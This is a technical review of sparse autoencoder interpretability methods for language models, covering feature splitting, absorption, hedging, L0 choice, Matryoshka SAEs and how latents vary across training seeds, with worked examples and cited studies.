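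Even the largest SAE lacked latents for many concepts within the model's knowledge. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have their own latent. The chance was about even when a concept's frequency in the text was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever fired. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which would together specify New York City.

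### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

A small example shows why an SAE might replace a general latent instead of adding specific ones beside it. Let g, l and d be perpendicular directions of length one. All base64 text contains g, letters also contain half of l, and digits also contain half of d:

letters: x = g + 0.5l

digits: x = g + 0.5d

If letters and digits are equally common, the best single latent points along their average. A dictionary could instead have separate latents for g, l and d, or one for letters and one for digits. The table uses least-squares coefficients and leaves out the SAE's offset.

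| Dictionary | Active latents per input | Total of coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.125 |
| Base64 in general, letters, digits | 2 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Letters in base64, digits in base64 | 1 | 1.12 | 0 |

The last two dictionaries both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the one without a general latent has a lower sparsity penalty. Every base64 input contains the direction g by construction, yet the accurate dictionary with the lowest penalty has no latent for g. The two latents that replace the general one have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share g.

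The same pressure can combine unrelated properties. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

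A single latent along the sum of two perpendicular directions lowers the total of the coefficients, as in the earlier example with (3,2). This requires only enough latents to cover the combinations, and it works even if blue things are square no more often than other things.

*Tree SAE* (2026) treats splitting, where an SAE learns specialised cases such as "punctuation mark and comma" without the general concept, as a separate problem from composition, where one latent represents a combination of independent features. Both happen in the colour-and-shape example, where the "blue" latent splits into three, each combining blue with a shape. The larger SAE has no single latent for blue, so a probe would need to add up three latents to detect it.

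### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete (no feature is left out) and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. As the dictionary grew, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

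Stitching is a method for comparing two SAEs by inserting latents from the larger one into the smaller one or exchanging latents between them. Each transferred latent keeps its encoder row, offset and decoder direction, so it still fires on the same inputs and adds the same vector, and only the latents around it change.

A latent that lowers the reconstruction error when inserted into the smaller SAE adds information that the SAE lacked, while one that raises the error probably repeats something the SAE already represents. In the base64 example, inserting the letter latent beside the broad one counts each letter twice and raises the squared error on letters from 0.125 to 1.125. Replacing the broad latent with both narrow ones lowers the error to zero. The same letter latent therefore raises the error in one dictionary and helps lower it in the other.

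Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Inserting novel latents into the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, while inserting reconstruction latents tended to raise it.

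The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents relative to the one with 768. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Inserting all the novel latents into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, about half the difference between the two SAEs. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain so many unmatched latents, since 94 per cent of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size.

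The researchers linked reconstruction latents with similar directions across the two SAEs and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, because Leask and colleagues report in the main text that swaps reduced it on average, but say in an appendix that swaps generally increased it. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by inserting novel latents and then swapping the rest.

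Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one latent in the smaller SAE linked to two in the larger one. In others, a latent in the larger SAE was close to several in the smaller one, which suggested composition.

The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the cosine threshold that best separated helpful from harmful insertions was 0.4 instead of 0.7. Shi and colleagues point out that the cosines form a continuous distribution. The number of novel latents therefore depends on the chosen threshold, although the drop in error shows that the smaller SAE missed something.

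### Breaking latents into meta-latents

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 units (meta-latents).

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test the descriptions of meta-latents, the researchers gave a language model those of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

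The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that many latents in large SAEs combine latents from smaller ones.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may be specific to each latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE reconstructs weights, and that they did not test the parts on activations or through interventions. The Einstein direction could contain a "scientist" component because Einstein and other scientists have similar effects on the model's output, even if the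 model never builds "Einstein" from "scientist".

A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity objective and dictionary size, so its parts may not be atomic either. The original experiment trained the meta-SAE on an SAE that was already fixed. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes training both together and penalising latents that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few parts. Researchers can therefore make latents harder to decompose, but the result then depends partly on the penalty they choose.

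The stitching results are evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results are evidence that the latents of large SAEs are not atomic. Adding latents fills gaps but also allows more combinations, so Leask and colleagues doubt that any single size would produce canonical units. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their tests, probes that used one latent became more accurate as the dictionary grew for some datasets but not for others. Larger SAEs were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though results did not worsen with every increase in size.

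No single dictionary size was best in a comparison with human labels, either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports how well SAE latents for CLIP, a model of images and text, match concepts that people had marked in images. On bird photographs, the match was best at 256, 512 or 2,048 latents, depending on the SAE design. On more varied scenes, the two designs that had peaked at small sizes did not show the same decline as the dictionary grew. Matching a concept to a group of latents worked better than matching it to one, as we would expect if SAEs often split these concepts.

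### A binary attribute spread over ten latents

The latents that replaced the base64 latent had recognisable meanings, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a case in which the replacements did not. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, an attribute with only two values.

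Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary by hand. For each name and each position, they averaged the activation vectors of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. They could then change an attribute by subtracting the vector for its old value and adding the vector for the new one. When an edit should have changed the answer, the model usually made the same prediction as when they copied in activations from a sentence that had the new value. Two vectors can therefore usefully describe the position attribute.

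The researchers trained SAEs on these sentences, using the vectors that determine which earlier words one attention head attends to. The SAEs gave a different description, repeatedly dividing the position attribute among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same position value. These sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them. SAEs trained from different random starting weights or on different sentences produced position latents more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the result.

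Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that had only two underlying categories. Each input was a fixed vector of length 2 or its negative, plus random noise with a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions. We might expect an ideal SAE to have two latents, one for each category. They calculated the lowest loss such an SAE could achieve and compared it with the loss of an SAE with 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution. The random SAE had a lower loss at every penalty up to about 7, above which the two ideal latents hardly fired.

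The reason is probably the amount of noise. The noise has an average squared length of 100, compared with 4 for the vector that distinguishes the categories, so two latents leave most of each input unexplained. An SAE with more latents can reconstruct some of the noise, which lowers its loss. When Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents, it found the two categories at moderate penalties. With many latents, training on the same data produced many active ones instead, so the number of latents determined whether the categories appeared as units.

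### Why an optimal dictionary splits a hierarchy

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) argues that a network may have a general concept of base64 even if a large SAE has latents for several kinds of base64 text but none for base64 in general, because the training objective would remove the general latent anyway.

Dorrell studies an idealised SAE that can choose the best coefficients for each input without relying on an encoder. At an optimum, no small change to the coefficients or directions can lower the loss, and this restricts which latents can appear together. For two latents, consider only the inputs on which the first is silent, and calculate

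(z₂ − average of z₂) / average of z₂

where z₂ is the second latent's coefficient, which is zero on at least some inputs, and the average is over all inputs. The cosine between the two decoder directions, with its sign reversed, must lie between the lowest and highest of these values.

Suppose the first latent is active on every dog and the second only on labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is inactive too, so the expression is always −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, so the two latents would have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a different latent for labradors.

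Letters and digits in base64 satisfy the condition. When the letter latent is inactive, the digit latent is sometimes zero and sometimes far above its average, so the expression ranges from −1 to a large positive number. This range allows the cosine of 0.8 in the earlier example. More generally, mutually exclusive categories are stable at any angle if each is present in fewer than half of the inputs.

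Splitting turns a hierarchy into categories that do not overlap. So does absorption, in which the general dog latent remains but stops firing on labradors. The training objective requires one of these changes whether or not the network represents dogs in general, so finding only narrow latents is not evidence for or against a general concept.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 frequently active latents, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on the web text used for training. Some pairs in the same SAE violated it on French and German Wikipedia articles and on computer code. For instance, a latent for French loan words fired throughout the French articles, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. In the training text, neither latent had been a special case of the other. Two latents can therefore form a hierarchy in one collection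 of texts and not in another, even with the same dictionary.

The theory also differs from Bricken and colleagues' account of an unlimited dictionary. With enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point, because a single latent pointing straight at an input gives the lowest coefficient total. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a latent, so some datasets need far fewer latents. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were active, one for each arm.

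A stronger penalty can also stop splitting earlier, since a new latent is worthwhile only if the error on some input exceeds a threshold set by the penalty. Experiments in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) fit this prediction. The researchers trained small networks on a task with a limited number of meaningful features, then trained SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as the networks had neurons. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found kept growing under a weak penalty, levelled off under stronger ones, and collapsed under the strongest.

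Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and the encoders of trained SAEs add constraints that the theory leaves out. The GPT-2 test covered every pair of the selected latents but only a sample of the larger groups.

### What the broad label described

A researcher could label one latent "base64" in the SAE with 512 latents. That latent no longer exists in the SAE with 4,096, and it is unclear what the label referred to.

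If the label referred to a set of inputs, it remains accurate, but it now applies to three latents together. The label "blue" would likewise apply to three of the nine colour-and-shape latents, and the two position labels in GPT-2 would apply to groups of latents that have no clear meaning individually. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes measuring how the activation energy of each latent in one dictionary is shared among the latents of another, so a latent does not need a single counterpart.

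If the label referred to a direction, it described an average of the directions for different kinds of input. In the worked example, the broad latent points along the average of the letter and digit directions, which differs from both of them and from g, the part they share.

If the label also referred to a role in the model, that role can be hard to recognise after a split. Liu and Deng show that when several latents each contain part of a direction that an attention head uses, testing them one at a time detects only a scaled-down version of the original effect. They suggest this is one possible reason fewer latents passed their tests in a Llama SAE with 32,768 latents than in a Gemma SAE with 16,384. Conversely, latents with different labels may all do the same thing. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the ten or more position latents in GPT-2 have distinct causal roles.

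Neither the small nor the large dictionary can establish that "base64" names a concept in the network. Better evidence would be that later layers respond the same way to the direction shared by letters, digits and encoded text, whichever of the three is present.

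## Features that stop firing or merge because of their neighbours

When a latent splits, it disappears from the larger dictionary, and a researcher can see this by comparing that dictionary with the smaller one. In absorption, the general latent remains and still looks like a detector for its concept, but it no longer fires on some cases that a more specific latent covers. Hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents, so a latent for one feature takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

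### How a specific latent silences a general one

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. The vector p represents a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c represents a child feature, such as the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent, and both have strength 1, so the activation vector is p + c for "short" and p for other words that start with S. An SAE can have one latent along p and another along c, or it can point the child's latent along the sum, (p + c)/√2.

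| | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent on other S words | 1 | 1 |
| Parent latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total of coefficients on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The same happens in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their total activation, because the second dictionary represents "short" with one latent rather than two.

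The parent's decoder direction is p in both dictionaries, but its read-out vector changes from p to p − c, as in the earlier example with (1,0) and (1,1). The new read-out vector gives 1 on p and 0 on p + c.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from the first dictionary to the second. They let δ be the amount of the parent's direction that the child's latent has taken over. The parent's encoder row is then p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the total on child inputs falls from 2 to 1. It reaches 1 instead of 1.41 because their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. If we fix its length at one, the total is

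1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which also falls all the way. Separate latents are therefore not a stable solution.

Sometimes the parent latent fires less strongly rather than stopping completely, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In one of their experiments with artificial data, the parent feature's strength varied, which a single child latent cannot represent. The parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had full strength, and not at all when the parent feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another experiment, the child feature occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present.

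### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at that word. For each probe, they then found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's weights. No SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

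In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for words that start with S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

Setting latent 1085, the latent for "short", to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the part of the latent's decoder direction that lay along the probe. The latent was therefore also supplying the information that the word starts with S.

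They then counted such cases automatically. For each letter, they identified the main latent, or several latents if the letter had split, for example into capital and lower-case L. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. One of these words counted as absorbed if one latent affected the model's answer much more than any other and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

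The cosine requirement is weak. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at each layer, so about one random direction in nine would meet it. Most of the evidence comes from the intervention, which changes the activation at the word itself. This has little effect after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so the measure does not work well in later layers. The measure also misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents, so it probably underestimates how much absorption occurs.

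Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 0.49 in an SAE of a common design with an L0 of 40.

Absorption does not explain every missed word. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 in which the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's words. No other latent had absorbed the rest, so these SAEs had no unit for the letter.

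### Whether the probe measures the right thing

Counting absorption requires a standard for when a latent should have fired, and here that is a supervised probe. But a probe can read a property that the model does not represent as one unit, as with the red triangles. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) makes a similar point about the letter L, which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. If a model has no single feature for S, a latent that fires on only some S words may not be missing anything the model treats as a unit.

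The experiment on "short" answers part of this objection, because it shows that the model uses the component along the probe when it names the letter. But this component may not be a single feature shared by all S words. The model could store each word's spelling separately, and the probe would then detect whatever those representations have in common. The prompts also ask for the first letter, so the results are limited evidence of how the model uses spelling in other tasks.

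The artificial data avoid this problem because the researchers chose the features themselves. Absorption still occurred, so an SAE can fail to recover a general feature that is known to exist. How often this happens in language models is less certain.

### One latent for two features

Hedging can occur with a single latent. Suppose that two perpendicular features of length one are each either present or absent. The first is present in 50 per cent of inputs, the second in 20 per cent, and both in 15 per cent. The latent has a direction d of length one, with no bias and no ReLU, so it reconstructs x as (d · x)d. The average squared error is the average of ‖x‖², which is 0.7, minus the average of (d · x)². If d is at an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, the average of (d · x)² is

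0.5 cos²θ + 0.2 sin²θ + 2 × 0.15 sinθ cosθ

This is largest when

tan 2θ = (2 × 0.15) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 1

so θ is 22.5 degrees. A latent that pointed exactly along the first feature would have an average error of 0.20, while the tilted one has an error of 0.14. Its coefficient is 0.92 when only the first feature is present, 1.31 when both are, and 0.38 when only the second is. The latent therefore also responds, more weakly, to inputs that contain only the second feature.

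In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with one latent on data of this kind. In one experiment, the second feature never occurred without the first and occurred in a fifth of the inputs that contained it. The formula predicts that the latent will contain 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first, and the trained latent contained about a quarter as much. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent hedging in either case, although it could when the features had only a weak positive correlation.

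Without a bias, the latent would tilt by about 17 degrees even if the features were independent, because they would still co-occur in 10 per cent of inputs. The trained SAEs had a bias, and when the features were independent, their latent learned only the first feature. The bias learned the second, with a strength equal to that feature's frequency.

### The comparison with omitted variables

Hedging resembles omitted-variable bias, in which a retained variable takes on part of the effect of a correlated variable that the researcher left out. Suppose we force the latent's coefficient to be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise. The best direction for the latent to add is then (1, 0.3), because 30 per cent of the inputs with the first feature also contain the second. This is the omitted-variable formula with δ = 0.3, and the direction is 16.7 degrees from the first feature.

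But an SAE also learns when the latent fires. Once the latent's encoder row tilts too, its activation responds to the second feature, and the best direction tilts further, to 22.5 degrees. Hedging therefore changes the measurement itself, which the regression analogy doesn't capture, because leaving current weight out of a regression changes the coefficient of birth weight but not each man's birth weight.

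Adding the missing unit helps in both cases. With two latents, the SAEs in these experiments recovered both correlated features exactly. But if one feature occurs only with the other, a second latent makes absorption possible.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | Positive or negative correlation |
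| Change in the affected latent | Its encoder row excludes the child, while its decoder direction stays the same | Its encoder row and decoder direction both tilt |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Usually more absorption | Less hedging |

Absorption doesn't change the general latent's decoder direction, so Chanin and colleagues could look for hedging in language models by tracking changes in decoder directions. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. This movement was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above the random level even at 65,536.

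In another test, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Adding it changed the direction of an old latent that fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. Of all the old latents, this one lost the largest component along the new latent's direction.

The word "absorption" also has another meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for the case in which one parent latent replaces the latents for its children. They suppose that k children are active at once, that each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length α, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate child latents cost λk, while a single parent latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so the parent alone is cheaper when

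λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Here the specific latents disappear, whereas in the first-letter experiments the general latent fails. Zhang and colleagues cite the median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder vectors to argue that hedging does not explain their results. But hedging tilts both vectors in the same way, so a high cosine does not rule it out.

### Setting L0 too low or too high

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data from five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered the features exactly. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started from this correct solution, training moved the SAE away from it. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each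 took on part of it, with the same sign as the correlation.

In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. When some of the active features cannot have their own latents, a latent that includes part of a correlated feature reconstructs more of the input. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

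Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them. An SAE that started with too high an L0 still learned the correct features when the researchers lowered L0 to 11, but one that started with too low an L0 kept many wrong latents after they raised it.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents contain parts of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents were also most accurate at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents mix correlated features.

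They caution that the measure is better at ruling out a value that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. For some SAEs, the measure is nearly flat over a wide range of values. A single value may also be too high for some latents and too low for others.

A low L0 therefore increases both hedging and absorption. Choosing the number of latents is harder, because having more latents reduces hedging but gives more opportunity for absorption.

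### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries of several sizes in one SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. It had to reconstruct the input separately from the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set, and training minimised the sum of the five errors.

In the earlier example, suppose that the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short". If the latent for S doesn't fire on "short", the full dictionary still uses one fewer latent, but the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error on that word is 2 instead of 1.

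At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. It explained less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent, compared with 72 per cent), and training took about 50 per cent longer.

In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" when a larger dictionary included a latent for that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general latent that still fired on both.

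However, the smallest dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. On its own, it would tilt the latent for S towards the most common S words. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

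When the children occurred in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all of them. With the best compromise weight, the parent latent still contained part of the most common child and partly excluded the rarest.

In Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved on both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. It led to better probing with a few latents, less splitting, and higher scores on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether removing a concept's latents harms a probe for that concept without affecting other probes. Larger weights scored better on a related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR).

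Later work by Chanin weakens some of this evidence. The original case for Matryoshka SAEs relied partly on two tests, TPP and SCR. Chanin found that TPP scores, and often SCR scores, fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse, and advises against using either test. Chanin did not examine the absorption measure in this work.

Artificial data provide a check independent of these tests. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the true features' directions and when they fired, despite poor reconstruction, but no type recovered the features perfectly.

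According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), at least one major public collection, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3, now uses a nested (Matryoshka) loss. But latents within a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or combine several concepts (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*).

### Relying on a label when the latent is silent

Suppose a researcher uses latent 6510 to find words that start with S. When it fires, the word probably starts with S, but the word may also start with S when it is silent, because another latent may carry that information. The usual way of labelling latents does not reveal this problem, since it uses only inputs on which the latent fires. A list of strong examples for latent 6510 would look the same whether or not it fires on "short".

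The missing cases tend to be the ones specific or common enough to have their own latents, so they are not a random sample. A latent labelled "deception" could detect most kinds of deception in a test but miss one kind entirely because that kind has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour. Choosing a different L0 does not solve the problem. In their first-letter experiments, latents in low-L0 SAEs missed many correct words, while latents in high-L0 SAEs fired on many wrong ones.

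The information is still in the SAE's reconstruction. In the example with p and c, the amount of the parent feature is

parent coefficient + child coefficient/√2

which is 0 + 1.41/1.41 = 1 for "short". But calculating it requires knowing which other latents contain the parent's direction. With thousands of possible child latents, a researcher who has labelled examples may find it easier to train a probe on the original activations.

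Absorption also limits what a researcher can change through one latent. Setting latent 6510 to zero has no effect on "short", because the latent is already at zero there. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B named by turning off one letter's latent and turning on another's, its answer switched completely for some words and not at all for others.

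## What changes when the same dictionary is trained again

Absorption and hedging depend on choices such as L0 and the number of latents. Latents can also change when these choices stay the same, because an SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs with the same model, data and settings but different seeds can end with different dictionaries.

### How many latents return

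The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two runs requires pairing their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

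Two SAEs for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the latent fired. Its partner in the other run fired on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. The seed would therefore determine whether a researcher with only one of these SAEs had a latent for such citations.

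Leask and colleagues found matches for 94 per cent of latents in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier results like this came from smaller SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, whereas their SAEs kept the k largest coefficients. In their comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with a sparsity penalty also agreed more across training runs.

Agreement can be high in a very small dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 15 latents five times on a reasoning model's activations. On average, 93.3 per cent of the latents, or 14 of the 15, matched a latent in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, but the agreement here may also be partly due to Venhoff and colleagues averaging the activations over whole sentences, which removes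 much of the detail about individual words.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with far less training data than it needs to learn reproducible latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors. For Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million vectors gave reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the latents matched. With 50 million vectors, 29 per cent matched.

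### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2 to measure how stable individual latents are. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a matching latent, meaning one whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the first latent's.

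The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and it was still about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

Unstable latents had little effect on the model. They fired at 0.18 per cent of text positions, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. This still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable latents did. These results are averages over ordinary text, however, so an unstable latent may still matter on the few inputs where it fires.

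The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents but only 11 per cent of those of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", while a stable one fired on "so as to" and similar phrases. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group 88 per cent of the time.

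A latent with a good description is not necessarily stable. The researchers repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, but many had descriptions that predicted their activations well.

### The same plane with different axes

When a latent from one run does not reappear in another, the second run may have missed that part of the activation space or described it using different directions. Suppose some activations vary within a plane, with every direction equally common. One run learns the axes (1,0) and (0,1), and another learns the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, (0.5,0.87) and (−0.87,0.5).

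The vector (1,3) has coefficients 1 and 3 in the first run and about 3.10 and 0.63 in the second. Both runs reconstruct it exactly. The coefficients have a smaller total in the second run for this vector and in the first run for others, but their average size over all directions is the same in both. So neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty favours one run's dictionary over the other's.

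At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the axis (0,1) counts as reappearing because its cosine with one of the new axes is 0.87. The axis (1,0) counts as missing because its cosines with the new axes are 0.5 and −0.87, even though both runs found the same plane. An SAE needs at least three latents to cover a whole plane because its coefficients can't be negative, but those latents could also differ by a rotation between runs.

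Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The first group reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The latents representing the plane still spanned similar subspaces from run to run.

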